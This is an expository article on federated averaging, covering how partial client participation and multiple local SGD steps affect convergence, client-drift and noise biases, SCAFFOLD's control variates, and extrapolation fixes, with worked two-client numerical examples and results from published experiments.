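# Federated averaging with partial client participation and local SGD steps: effects on convergence and exposure to attack

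## How a round of federated averaging works

Federated averaging (FedAvg) trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its many holders. A central server sends the current model to some of the holders, each of them trains it further on its own data, and the server averages the resulting models and repeats the process. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method with mobile phones in mind. The text and photos on a phone are good training material, but their privacy and volume make uploading them to a data centre unattractive.

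Phones are still the largest setting. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, a typical deployment has between a million and ten billion data holders, or clients. The server selects 50 to 5,000 of them for each round (one cycle of sending, training and averaging), and a model needs some 500 to 10,000 rounds. A phone is usually available only while it is charging, idle and on unmetered Wi-Fi. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) puts the share available at any one time at typically less than 1%. Of the phones that start a round, 5% or more drop out before the end, for instance because the owner picks up the phone or the connection fails. The older of the two systems compared in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) ran 3,000 rounds over 38 days and used 8.5 million different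 devices, an average of about 2,800 new ones per round, so a given phone may well train a given model only once.

Hospitals are the other standard case. Boutros (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, points out that a disease may have many patients in total, but their records are scattered across health systems that cannot easily pool them. Such a federation has perhaps 2 to 100 clients, which are nearly always online and can all take part in every round. With phones, communication is usually the slow part. Much of FedAvg's design follows from this, as clients do extra computation so that training needs fewer rounds.

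### The objective, and two kinds of variation

Number the clients 1 to n. Let x stand for the model's parameters and $f_i(x)$ for the loss on client i's data, that is, the average penalty for the model's errors there. Training tries to minimise a weighted average of these losses:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\,f_i(x),\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i=1.$$

If $p_i$ is client i's share of all the training examples, f is the loss on the clients' pooled data. If $p_i = 1/n$, a person who types ten messages a month gets the same weight as one who types ten thousand. For phones, even n is hard to define, because it is unclear whether to count a phone that never meets the charging condition. Wang, Charles and colleagues therefore replace the sum with an expectation over a population of clients.

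The gradient $\nabla f_i(x)$ is the list of slopes of $f_i$, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent moves the parameters the opposite way, by the gradient times a step size. Computing the slope over every example is expensive. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a cheaper estimate $g_i(x)$ from a small random batch, which is right on average and wrong by some random amount on any single batch. The gradient noise σ² is a bound on the size of that error:

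$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_i(x)-\nabla f_i(x)\|^2\le\sigma^2 .$$

A second kind of variation lies between clients. Their data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if every client's examples are random draws from one common source, as when someone shuffles a dataset and deals it out like cards. Real clients are non-IID: they write in different languages, or treat different patients. The heterogeneity ζ² measures what this does to the gradients. With equal weights,

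$$\zeta^2\;\ge\;\frac{\|\nabla f_1(x)-\nabla f(x)\|^2+\dots+\|\nabla f_n(x)-\nabla f(x)\|^2}{n}\quad\text{for every }x.$$

Larger batches reduce σ² but do not change ζ². IID data make ζ² small, though not exactly zero, because two finite random samples differ slightly.

### The algorithm

The server starts from an initial model $x^0$ and repeats the following for rounds t = 0, 1, …, T − 1.

1. The server samples a set $\mathcal{S}_t$ of S clients out of the n.
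2. It sends them the current model $x^t$.
3. Each sampled client sets its local model to $x_i^{t,0}=x^t$ and takes K steps of SGD on its own data, with local step size η: $x_i^{t,k+1}=x_i^{t,k}-\eta\,g_i(x_i^{t,k})$ for k = 0, …, K − 1.
4. It sends back its update, the difference between the model it ended with and the model it received: $\Delta_i^t=x_i^{t,K}-x^t$.
5. The server averages the updates over the sampled clients: $\Delta^t=\sum_{i\in\mathcal{S}_t}p_i\Delta_i^t\,\big/\sum_{i\in\mathcal{S}_t}p_i$.
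6. It moves the shared model by that average times a server step size: $x^{t+1}=x^t+\eta_s\Delta^t$.

Theorists mostly assume that the server draws clients uniformly without replacement in step 1, as *On Federated Averaging with Partial Participation under a General Variance Condition* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does. A real server, however, can choose only among the phones that are available. Clients outside the sample do nothing and store nothing. When every client participates (S = n), researchers usually call the scheme local SGD.

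The averaging depends on step 2, because broadcasting $x^t$ gives every client in a round the same starting parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks, each network on its own 600 images, and then averaged the two sets of parameters. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone.

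In most of the theory, K in step 3 is the same for every client. In the original algorithm, the engineer instead fixes a batch size and a number of epochs (passes over the local data), so K is the number of epochs times the number of local examples, divided by the batch size. A client with more data therefore takes more steps and tends to produce a larger update, which also gets more weight in the average.

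The denominator in step 5 is missing from early versions of the founding paper, *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks* (2016). Their pseudocode adds up the models of all n clients, each weighted by its share of the total data, although only S clients have returned a model. If a programmer applies those weights to only the S returned models, with 100 equal clients and S = 10, the weights sum to 0.1 and every parameter of the averaged model shrinks to about a tenth of its proper value. If the weights are applied to updates instead, the model moves in the right direction but only a tenth as far, and a server step size of 10 would hide the mistake completely. The fourth version, from January 2023, corrects the line, and the pseudocode now has an erratum note beside it.

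Normalising also has a side effect when clients differ in size. With S = 1, the sampled client always gets a weight of 1, so under uniform sampling a client with ten examples determines the new model as often as one with ten thousand, whatever their $p_i$ in the objective. Wang, Huang and colleagues assume equal weights, which avoid this mismatch.

### One round in numbers

Suppose two clients train a model with a single parameter x. Client 1 has the loss $f_1(x)=\tfrac12(x-4)^2$, with gradient x − 4 and its minimum at x = 4. Client 2 has the loss $f_2(x)=\tfrac32x^2$, with gradient 3x and its minimum at x = 0. With equal weights, the gradient of the shared objective is 2x − 2, so its minimum is at x = 1. The shared model starts at x = 2, with η = 0.1, $\eta_s=1$ and K = 2. Both clients take part, and there is no gradient noise.

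| | Client 1 | Client 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model received | 2 | 2 |
| First gradient | −2 | 6 |
| After step 1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Second gradient | −1.8 | 4.2 |
| After step 2 | 2.38 | 0.98 |
| Update | +0.38 | −1.02 |

The average update is −0.32, so the new shared model is 1.68. If the clients had synchronised after every step, the model would have reached 1.8 after one round and 1.64 after two. FedAvg moved it nearly as far in a single round. The results differ slightly because the clients computed their second gradients at 2.2 and 1.4 instead of at a common point. If the server had received an update from only one client, the new model would have been 2.38 or 0.98, depending on which client was sampled. Those two outcomes average to 1.68, but 2.38 is further from the optimum than the starting point was.

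With K = 1 the second row of gradients disappears. Each update is then $-\eta\,g_i(x^t)$, every client evaluates its gradient at the same shared model, and with equal weights the server's move becomes

$$x^{t+1}=x^t-\eta_s\eta\,\frac1S\sum_{i\in\mathcal{S}_t}g_i(x^t).$$

This is ordinary distributed SGD, with one batch spread over S clients and a step size of $\eta_s\eta$. McMahan and colleagues use a variant called FedSGD as their baseline, in which each sampled client computes a single gradient on all of its local data.

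At K = 1, only the product of the local step size η and the server step size $\eta_s$ matters. With more local steps, the two have different effects, because η controls how far apart the local models move and $\eta_s$ only rescales the result. If we repeat the example with η = 0.01 and $\eta_s=10$, the round ends at 1.608, very close to the 1.6 that a single shared gradient step of size 0.2 would give. The local models hardly move, so FedAvg is almost the same as SGD with a large step. The original algorithm uses $\eta_s=1$, which means the server simply averages the clients' models. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2020) finds that $\eta_s=1$ does not necessarily minimise the error bound, and that a small local step with a fairly large server step can reduce the effect of heterogeneity but cannot remove it. Engineers often set $\eta_s$ above 1, according to *FedDuA* (2025).

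The same example shows that a constant ζ² cannot always bound the average squared distance between the clients' gradients and their mean. At x = 2 the gradients are −2 and 6, each 4 away from their mean, so the average squared distance is 16. At a general x it is (x + 2)², which grows without limit. A common fix lets the bound grow with the global gradient, to $\zeta^2+\psi^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$ for some constant ψ; here ζ² = 18 and ψ² = ½ are enough. Wang, Huang and colleagues show that even this can fail by constructing two smooth one-parameter losses, both bounded below, for which no finite pair of constants works. They instead use the gap between the lowest value of the shared loss and the average of the clients' own lowest losses. This gap is 3 − 0 = 3 in the example, and using it requires no condition on gradients far from the optimum.

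### The founding experiments

McMahan and colleagues trained over 2,000 models to find out how S and K affect the number of rounds. Most of the runs used MNIST, whose 60,000 training images of handwritten digits they divided among 100 clients, 600 each. For the IID version, they shuffled the images first. For the non-IID version, they sorted them by digit, cut the sorted list into 200 shards of 300 images and gave each client two shards, so most clients had images of only two digits. They called this split pathological and meant it as a stress test. For every setting, they tried a grid of typically 11 to 13 local step sizes, kept the best one, and counted the rounds until test accuracy first reached a target. The target was 99% for their convolutional network (CNN), a standard type of image model, which had about 1.7 million parameters.

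Sampling more clients reduced the number of rounds most on the non-IID data. With 5 epochs and a batch size of 10, which makes K = 300, the CNN needed 956 rounds with one client per round, 206 with ten and 97 with all hundred. On IID data it needed 50, 18 and 16. But the total number of client turns in the non-IID runs rose from 956 at S = 1 to 2,060 at S = 10 and 9,700 at S = 100, because each extra client reduced the number of rounds by less than the one before. McMahan and colleagues chose a tenth of the clients for most of their other runs.

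With S fixed at ten, they varied the local work:

| Local steps K | Epochs | Batch size | Rounds, IID | Rounds, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (FedSGD) | 1 | all 600 | 626 | 483 |
| 5 | 5 | all 600 | 179 | 1,000 |
| 12 | 1 | 50 | 65 | 600 |
| 20 | 20 | all 600 | 234 | 672 |
| 60 | 1 | 10 | 34 | 350 |
| 60 | 5 | 50 | 29 | 334 |
| 240 | 20 | 50 | 32 | 426 |
| 300 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 229 |
| 1,200 | 20 | 10 | 18 | 173 |

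On IID data, going from 1 to 1,200 steps cut the rounds from 626 to 18, a factor of 35. On non-IID data, the same change cut them from 483 to 173, a factor of 2.8, and three of the settings in between were slower than FedSGD. FedSGD makes one pass over a client's data per round and the 1,200-step setting makes twenty, so the total number of passes fell from 626 to 360 on IID data but rose from 483 to 3,460 on non-IID data. The non-IID clients therefore did about seven times the work to save under two thirds of the rounds. One epoch with batches of 10 was a much better tradeoff on non-IID data, taking 350 passes and 350 rounds.

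These counts are rough. Two settings that appear in both sets of runs gave different results. Ten clients with K = 300 on non-IID data took 206 rounds in one set and 229 in the other, and five full-batch steps on IID data took 339 and 179. Counting rounds to the first crossing of the target also favors runs whose accuracy fluctuates. The gap between 600 or 672 rounds and FedSGD's 483 may therefore be partly due to chance. The slowdown at K = 5 is harder to attribute to chance, since that setting took 1,000 rounds in one set and 1,100 in the other. The 35-fold gain on IID data is far too large to be explained by such noise.

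McMahan and colleagues got different results with a more natural split, in which each speaking role in Shakespeare's plays was a client (1,146 in all) and the network learned to predict the next character. On this non-IID data, an average of 37 local steps cut the rounds from 3,906 to 41, a factor of 95. When they shuffled the lines and divided them evenly among the clients, the rounds fell from 2,488 to 192, a factor of 13. They guessed that a few roles with a great many lines made local training especially productive. These results show that knowing only that data is non-IID is not enough to predict how much local steps will help, and the two-digit MNIST split is one extreme case. On their largest task, predicting the next word in posts from over 500,000 authors with 200 clients per round, FedAvg reached the target accuracy in 35 rounds and FedSGD in 820.

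However, more local training did not always help. On the Shakespeare task, very large numbers of epochs with a fixed local step size made FedAvg plateau or diverge. On the word-prediction task, five epochs did slightly worse than one. The MNIST CNN showed no significant slowdown from long local training, but a smaller network on the non-IID digits needed 497 rounds at K = 600 and 738 at K = 1,200. McMahan and colleagues suggested reducing local work later in training, just as engineers already shrink the step size.

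An engineer who runs FedAvg therefore chooses two numbers, S and K. A large K lets local models move towards their own clients' optima (client drift). A small S adds sampling noise, and if some clients are available more often than others, the model can also converge to the wrong point. S also affects how many Byzantine clients, which may send any update they like, take part in a given round. K affects how far honest updates differ from one another, and so how hard it is to detect a malicious update among them. It also affects what an update reveals about the client's data.

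## Client drift from local steps on differing data

A client computes its first local gradient at the shared model $x^t$, its second wherever the first step led, and so on for K steps. When clients' data differ, the local models move towards their own clients' optima, and this movement is client drift. It harms the shared model only as far as it survives averaging. Sun and Tao (2026), in *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning*, isolate the part that survives. They compare the average gradient that the clients used during the round with the gradient at the model they all started from:

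$$d^t=\frac1K\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f_i(x_i^{t,k})-\nabla f_i(x^t)\big].$$

When $K = 1$, every client computes its only gradient at $x^t$, so $d^t = 0$. When $K > 1$, $d^t$ is a systematic error in the direction of the server's step, which we call drift bias.

Gradient noise behaves differently, because its errors average to zero. Write $h=\eta_s\eta K$ for the total step of a round, $v^t$ for the variance of the averaged direction, and L for the smoothness constant (the gradient of a loss changes by at most L times the distance moved). If h is at most 1/L, Sun and Tao's bound on progress is

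$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(x^t)\|^2\le\frac{2\,(f(x^0)-f_{\text{low}})}{hT}+\frac1T\sum_t\mathbb{E}\|d^t\|^2+\frac{Lh}{T}\sum_t\mathbb{E}\,v^t,$$

where $f_{\text{low}}$ is a lower bound on the loss. The variance term has a factor h in front, so smaller steps suppress it, and larger batches reduce $v^t$ itself. The drift term has no such factor. It shrinks only if the local paths get shorter, through a smaller η or K, or if the clients' errors cancel.

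Many proofs use a cruder quantity, the mean squared distance between the local models and $x^t$. By smoothness, L² times that distance is an upper bound on $\|d^t\|^2$, but the distance also includes movement due to random noise and ordinary progress. Tovmasyan, Hanzely and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCAFFOLD under Hessian Similarity* that clients can move far from the starting model while staying close to one another, which is what training is meant to achieve. *CovFedAvg* (2026) instead measures a client's distance from the path that gradient descent on the shared loss would take from the same start. Its bound on that distance assumes exact gradients, so it does not account for noise.

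### Two clients, exact gradients, and the wrong answer

Take two equally weighted clients with the losses

$$f_1(x)=\tfrac12x^2,\qquad f_2(x)=\tfrac12\cdot4\,(x-10)^2 .$$

The two clients' gradients are x and 4(x − 10). The average gradient is (5x − 40)/2, so the true optimum is x = 8. Both clients take part in every round, neither has gradient noise, and $\eta_s=1$.

When a round starts at the optimum with η = 0.1 and K = 2, the two clients' gradients are 8 and −8. The first local steps move the local models to 7.2 and 8.8, which still average to 8. The gradients are then 7.2 and −4.8, which no longer cancel. The second steps end at 6.48 and 9.28, which average to 7.88, so FedAvg has moved the shared model away from the optimum. By the definition above, $d^t$ is 0.6, and the model has moved by −ηK · 0.6 = −0.12.

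To find where it stops, note that each local step multiplies client 1's distance from its own optimum by 1 − η, and client 2's by 1 − 4η. Over a whole round the factors are

$$a=(1-\eta)^K,\qquad b=(1-4\eta)^K,$$

and a shared model x becomes $\tfrac12\big[ax+10+b(x-10)\big]$. Setting the result equal to x and solving gives the fixed point

$$\bar x=\frac{10\,(1-b)}{(1-a)+(1-b)} .$$

In one round, the two clients cover fractions 1 − a and 1 − b of the distance to their own optima. FedAvg settles at the average of these optima, 0 and 10, weighted by those fractions. Each round multiplies the distance to the settling point by (a + b)/2, shown in the last column of the table.

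| K | Share covered, client 1 | Share covered, client 2 | FedAvg settles at | Factor per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 8 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 19% | 64% | 7.71 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 41% | 92% | 6.93 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 65% | 99% | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 88% | almost 100% | 5.32 | 0.06 |
| no limit | 100% | 100% | 5 | 0 |

The true optimum weights the clients by curvature, in the ratio 1 to 4. A single local step preserves that ratio, since client 1 moves 10% of the way to its own optimum and client 2 moves 40%. With more steps, client 2 gets close to its optimum and its gradient shrinks while client 1 is still moving, so the ratio approaches 1 to 1.

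A larger K therefore makes the model converge faster, but to a worse point. Starting from x = 0, the model is closer to 8 with K = 10 than with K = 1 for the first four rounds. In the fifth round, K = 1 overtakes, reaching 6.10 against 6.04, and after that only K = 1 makes significant progress.

This also happens with losses that are not quadratic. *Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging's Bias and Federated Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation* (Mangold, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) proves that FedAvg with exact gradients and a constant step size η of at most 1/(2L) converges to a single point, which generally differs from the optimum. The proof assumes full participation and that every client's loss is strongly convex, with curvature of at least some μ > 0 in every direction. Each round multiplies the squared distance to the limit by at most $(1-\eta\mu)^K$.

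### Why curvature matters as much as the pull

For small steps there is a simple formula for the gap between the limit $\bar x$ and the optimum $x^\star$. Suppose all clients start at $x^\star$, and write $H_i$ for the Hessian of client i's loss there (the matrix of second derivatives, which describes curvature) and H for the average of the $H_i$. After k local steps client i has moved by about $-\eta k\nabla f_i(x^\star)$, so its gradient has changed by about $-\eta k H_i\nabla f_i(x^\star)$. The sum of k from 0 to K − 1 is K(K − 1)/2. Averaging over clients, the unwanted part of the direction is $-\tfrac{\eta(K-1)}{2}$ times the mean of $H_i\nabla f_i(x^\star)$, and the model moves until the shared gradient balances it. Since the client gradients at $x^\star$ average to zero, replacing $H_i$ by $H_i-H$ changes nothing, and the result is the first-order bias of Mangold and colleagues:

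$$\bar x-x^\star=\frac{\eta(K-1)}{2}\;H^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(H_i-H)\,\nabla f_i(x^\star)\;+\;O(\eta^2K^2).$$

In the example the curvatures are 1 and 4, with mean 2.5, and the gradients at 8 are 8 and −8. Multiplying each curvature's deviation from the mean by the matching gradient and averaging gives ½[(−1.5)(8) + (1.5)(−8)] = −12, and dividing by 2.5 gives −4.8. With η = 0.01 and K = 2 the predicted bias is 0.005 × (−4.8) = −0.024, so FedAvg should settle at 7.976. The exact fixed point is 7.9756. The formula is rougher with η = 0.1 and K = 2, where it gives 7.76 and the exact value is 7.71.

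Each term of the sum is a curvature difference times a gradient. The sum is therefore zero if all clients share an optimum, because every gradient in the formula is then zero, or if all clients have the same curvature, because every $H_i-H$ is then zero, however far apart their optima lie. If client 2 instead has the loss ½(x − 10)², the true optimum is 5, both clients move the same fraction of the distance to their own optima, and FedAvg settles at exactly 5 for every K. Ten local steps at η = 0.1 from x = 5 take the two clients to 1.74 and 8.26, nearly two thirds of the way to their own optima, and the average is still 5. The heterogeneity ζ² is 25 here, and moving the optima further apart would increase it without limit but still cause no bias.

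Drift moves FedAvg away from the true optimum when the clients' gradients, which cancel at $x^\star$, shrink at different rates during the local steps. If the losses are quadratic with equal curvature, the gradients shrink at the same rate and the average of the client optima is the true optimum. The usual picture of drift omits this dependence on curvature. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2020) illustrates drift with two clients whose local models move toward their own optima, so that the server moves toward the average of those optima instead of the true one. This describes the bottom row of the table, where FedAvg ends at 5, halfway between 0 and 10. For losses that are not quadratic, equal Hessians at $x^\star$ remove only the first-order term, because curvature may still differ along the clients' paths.

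Disagreement between the returned models is a poor measure of the damage from client drift. Sun and Tao discuss FedInit, in which each client stores the point where it last finished training and starts its next round displaced to the opposite side of the shared model. In their example of two clients with equal curvature and optima at −1 and 1, a moderate displacement brings the returned models closer together, but their average is correct with or without it.

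### A second bias, from gradient noise

Stochastic gradients also shift the point where FedAvg settles, even if all clients have identical data. Suppose every client's loss has its minimum at 0, with curvature 4 to the right and 1 to the left, and each stochastic gradient is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. A client starts at 0 and takes two steps with η = 0.1. The first step takes it to 0.1 or −0.1. At 0.1 the true gradient is 0.4, so the second step takes the client to 0.06 on average. At −0.1 the true gradient is −0.1, so the second step takes it to −0.09 on average. The mean result is −0.015. Averaging a million identical clients would also give about −0.015, although they all started at the optimum and their noise has mean zero.

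A quadratic loss has the same curvature on both sides, so there the noise passes through without shifting the mean. Adding noise to the two-client example makes the shared model fluctuate around 7.71 for K = 2 but leaves the centre of the fluctuation where it was. For general losses and identical clients, Mangold and colleagues calculate the average displacement to first order. With a single parameter it is

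$$-\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{4n}\cdot\frac{f'''(x^\star)}{f''(x^\star)^2},$$

with σ² the noise variance at the optimum. (Their 2024 paper prints the general formula without the minus sign.) The third derivative measures how lopsided the loss is, and the model spends more of its time on the flatter side. This leading term comes from jitter in the shared model, which also exists at K = 1 and shrinks as 1/n because averaging calms it. The jitter of the separate local models within a round, as in the example, adds a further shift of order η²K that does not shrink with n. When clients differ and losses are not quadratic, the heterogeneity bias and the noise bias simply add up to first order.

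### The least that drift can cost

A constant step size leaves a permanent bias, but the server can lower the step size over time. Karimireddy and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can help. Their measure of heterogeneity is a constant G for which, together with some B ≥ 1,

$$\frac{\|\nabla f_1(x)\|^2+\dots+\|\nabla f_n(x)\|^2}{n}\;\le\;B^2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2+G^2\quad\text{for every }x.$$

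This is the growing bound $\zeta^2+\psi^2\|\nabla f\|^2$ from the first section in other letters, with G = ζ and B² = 1 + ψ². The constant μ is again a lower bound on curvature, this time of the shared loss. For any positive G and μ there are losses on which FedAvg with K ≥ 2, every client present and exact gradients has, after T rounds, an error of at least the order of

$$f(x^T)-f(x^\star)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{G^2}{\mu T^2},$$

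unless the starting error was already smaller than that. The step sizes may change from round to round and even adapt to the run, as long as all clients use the same one and it stays at or below 1/μ. The server step size is 1.

The construction again uses two clients with one parameter, $f_1(x)=\mu x^2+Gx$ and $f_2(x)=-Gx$. Their average is ½μx², which is minimized at 0. Client 2's gradient has constant magnitude G, while client 1's gradient shrinks as it approaches its own optimum. The first-order formula gives a bias of η(K − 1)G/2. Each round removes only a fraction of about μηK of the initial error, so removing most of it within T rounds requires ηK to be at least about 1/(μT). The bias is then of order G/(μT), and substituting it into ½μx² gives a loss of order G²/(μT²). A smaller step would reduce the bias but leave too much of the initial error.

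Reaching an error ε takes on the order of $G/\sqrt{\mu\varepsilon}$ rounds, so an error 10,000 times smaller needs 100 times as many. Gradient descent on the shared loss needs a number of rounds that grows only with log(1/ε). The bound describes the worst losses with a given G, and those losses have different curvatures (2μ and 0). It does not imply that a large G slows convergence in every federation, as the equal-curvature example shows.

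### Smaller and separate step sizes

The simplest remedy is to shrink η as training proceeds, but this requires more rounds. In the two-client example, ending within 0.001 of the optimum requires 2.4 η(K − 1) ≤ 0.001. For large K and $\eta_s=1$, each round then removes only about a thousandth of the remaining distance. Lowering K late in training, as McMahan and colleagues suggested, similarly reduces the bias and saves local computation, but it gives up the faster progress per round that local steps are meant to provide.

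A server step size $\eta_s$ above 1 avoids the slowdown. The fixed point is the model at which the average update is zero, so $\eta_s$ does not move it. With K = 10, η = 0.1 and $\eta_s=1$, FedAvg settled at 6.04 and multiplied the distance to that point by 0.18 per round. With η = 0.001 and $\eta_s=33$, it converges almost as fast, with a factor of 0.19, and settles at 7.978.

But with η this small, FedAvg is almost the same as SGD with a large step, as in the first section's example, so the local steps no longer contribute much. This is why Karimireddy and colleagues fix $\eta_s=1$ in their lower bound. With noisy gradients, the K steps still help somewhat by averaging K batches, but one step on a batch K times as large would do the same.

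### SCAFFOLD

Karimireddy and colleagues' SCAFFOLD algorithm keeps the long local steps and corrects their direction. Each client stores a control variate, a vector $c_i$ that estimates the client's own gradient. The server stores $c$, the average of all $n$ control variates. All of these vectors can start at zero. One round runs as follows.

1. The server samples S clients and sends them the model $x^t$ and the vector c.
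2. Each sampled client takes K corrected steps: $x_i^{t,k+1}=x_i^{t,k}-\eta\,\big(g_i(x_i^{t,k})-c_i+c\big)$.
3. It computes a new control variate $c_i^+=c_i-c+\dfrac{x^t-x_i^{t,K}}{K\eta}$, which works out as the average of the K raw gradients it has just used. Alternatively, it spends an extra pass over its data on the gradient at $x^t$, which can be more stable.
4. It sends back its update and the change $c_i^+-c_i$, and stores $c_i^+$ for next time.
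5. The server applies the averaged update as in FedAvg and adds $\frac1n\sum_{i\in\mathcal{S}_t}(c_i^+-c_i)$ to c.

The correction subtracts the client's last measured gradient from each local gradient and adds the average across all clients. In the two-client example, the ideal values are $c_1=8$ and $c_2=-8$, the gradients at the true optimum, with c = 0. Client 1 then follows x − 8 and client 2 follows 4(x − 10) + 8 = 4(x − 8). Both now have their optimum at 8, so they move toward the same point however many local steps they take. The clients estimate these values during training. Starting from x = 8 with all control variates at zero, η = 0.1 and K = 2, the first round is plain FedAvg and ends at 7.88. The next three end at 7.91, 7.95 and 7.97, while FedAvg would have continued down to 7.71.

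*Subspace Optimization for Efficient Federated Learning under Heterogeneous Data* (2026) contains a bound that separates what the correction can and cannot reach. For a variant of SCAFFOLD that trains in a smaller subspace of the parameters, *Subspace Optimization for Efficient Federated Learning under Heterogeneous Data* (2026) bounds the squared distances of a client's local models from their start, summed over the round, by

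$$6K^2\eta^2\sigma^2+12K^3\eta^2\,\|\nabla f_i(x^t)-c_i+c\|^2 .$$

Over K local steps, the sum of a client's squared distances from its starting model has a noise term that grows as K² and a gradient term that grows as K³. The noise term grows more slowly because independent noise partly cancels from step to step, while a steady gradient accumulates. Accurate control variates leave only the gradient shared across clients in the K³ term, and they don't reduce the noise term.

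In Karimireddy and colleagues' analysis, heterogeneity disappears from the number of rounds altogether. For strongly convex losses SCAFFOLD reaches error ε, up to logarithmic factors, in

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu KS\varepsilon}+\frac{L}{\mu}+\frac nS$$

rounds. For non-convex losses, where ε bounds the squared gradient instead, the count is of order $\frac{L\sigma^2F}{KS\varepsilon^2}+\left(\frac nS\right)^{2/3}\frac{LF}{\varepsilon}$, with F the initial gap $f(x^0)-f(x^\star)$. Neither expression contains G. The term n/S is the average number of rounds between a client's turns, during which its control variate goes stale. With all clients present the strongly convex rate equals that of SGD with batches K times as large. *Minibatch vs Local SGD for Heterogeneous Distributed Learning* (2020) objects that these bounds therefore show no advantage over the simpler method when everybody takes part.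 Tovmasyan and colleagues have since proved one for convex losses with exact gradients: the error after T rounds is of order (L/K + τ)/T, where τ, the second-order heterogeneity, measures how far clients' curvatures differ.

In the original experiments, Karimireddy and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple convex classifier, on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits. They divided the data among 100 clients, sampled 20 per round, tuned η for each method and counted the rounds needed to reach 50% accuracy. In one setting they sorted all the data by label, and in the other they gave each client 10% shuffled data and sorted the rest. SGD, with one full-batch gradient per client and round, took 317 rounds on the fully sorted data and 365 on the slightly mixed data.

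| K | FedAvg, sorted | SCAFFOLD, sorted | FedAvg, 10% shuffled | SCAFFOLD, 10% shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 258 | 77 | 74 | 62 |
| 25 | 428 | 152 | 34 | 20 |
| 50 | 711 | 286 | 25 | 16 |
| 100 | over 1,000 | 266 | 18 | 11 |

On fully sorted data, FedAvg gets steadily worse as K increases, as the theory of drift predicts. SCAFFOLD also gets worse before it levels off, but it stays ahead of SGD. Shuffling a tenth of the data affects the number of rounds more than switching algorithms does, and FedAvg with 100 local steps then needs 18 rounds instead of over 1,000. In a smaller test with a two-layer neural network on the sorted data, SCAFFOLD reached 80.1% accuracy after 1,000 rounds, FedAvg 78.7% and SGD 76.6%. Karimireddy and colleagues call these results preliminary.

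SCAFFOLD has performed less well on larger networks. Tovmasyan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the CIFAR-10 photographs for 400 rounds with ten clients, all participating in every round. They compared SCAFFOLD with minibatch SGD, using the same number of gradient samples per round. With K = 40, SCAFFOLD clearly beat minibatch SGD when the clients' data were IID, but did worse when they divided the classes very unevenly among the clients, which is the case SCAFFOLD was designed for. The best local step size in the uneven case was 0.00003, compared with 0.2 on IID data, so the local models hardly moved. They also saw spikes in the loss. A plausible reason is that a control variate from the previous round poorly approximates the gradient of a network whose curvature is large and changes quickly.

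SCAFFOLD also has practical drawbacks. It doubles the size of messages in both directions, and each client must store a vector as large as the model between the rounds it joins. Hospitals can do this easily. But a phone that trains a given model only once never uses the control variate it stores. With millions of phones, almost all the control variates averaged into c are still zero, so SCAFFOLD behaves essentially like FedAvg but sends more data.

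Stale control variates can slow convergence even when FedAvg has no client drift. If all clients have identical losses and exact gradients, FedAvg does not drift because every sampled client computes the same K steps of gradient descent. The error of the averaged model after T rounds is then at most of order LD²/(KT), where D is the initial distance from the optimum. Under SCAFFOLD with S < n, however, clients hold different control variates because they last refreshed them in different rounds. Tovmasyan and colleagues show that for any constant η up to 1/L there are identical convex losses on which the error is at least a constant times LD²/T. This constant depends on S/n but not on K, so beyond some point additional local steps bring no gain.

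For several years, it was unclear whether SCAFFOLD with full participation needs fewer gradients per client when more clients join. Under linear speed-up, each of n clients needs only a fraction 1/n of the gradients. Karimireddy and colleagues obtained this with a server step size of √S, but that makes the algorithm more like large-batch SGD. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (Mangold, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) proves linear speed-up with $\eta_s=1$ for strongly convex losses. Its error bound contains a noise term of order ησ²/(nμ), and the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is now the distance from the optimum. Each client's control variate stays noisy however many clients there are, but the errors are nearly uncorrelated across clients, so they largely cancel in the average.

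The speed-up holds up to a maximum number of clients, which is lower for losses with a larger third derivative and higher when the desired accuracy is higher. Quadratic losses have no such maximum. In their simulations with K = 100, the error in linear regression kept falling as the number of clients rose from 10 to 10,000, while in logistic regression, which is not quadratic, it stopped improving at 1,000. In the same analysis, SCAFFOLD does not remove the noise bias. To first order, its remaining bias equals that of FedAvg with identical clients. Luo, Stich and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting LocalSGD and SCAFFOLD* that proofs of an advantage over minibatch SGD often rest on strong assumptions, such as strong convexity, which neural networks do not satisfy.

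### Richardson–Romberg extrapolation

Both biases are proportional to η to first order, so doubling the step size roughly doubles them. Mangold and colleagues use this in their 2024 paper. The server runs FedAvg once with local step size η and once with 2η, and combines the two results:

$$x_{\text{RR}}=2\,x^{(\eta)}-x^{(2\eta)} .$$

If the first run is off by δ and the second by 2δ, doubling the first result and subtracting the second cancels the error. This method is called Richardson–Romberg extrapolation. In the two-client example with K = 2, the runs with η = 0.01 and 0.02 settle at 7.9756 and 7.9503. Combining them gives 8.0009, which reduces the error from 0.024 to 0.0009. The method works less well with longer local paths, because the bias is no longer proportional to η. At η = 0.1 and K = 10, the two runs settle at 6.04 and 5.28, and the combination is 6.80, which is closer to 8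 than either run but still far from it.

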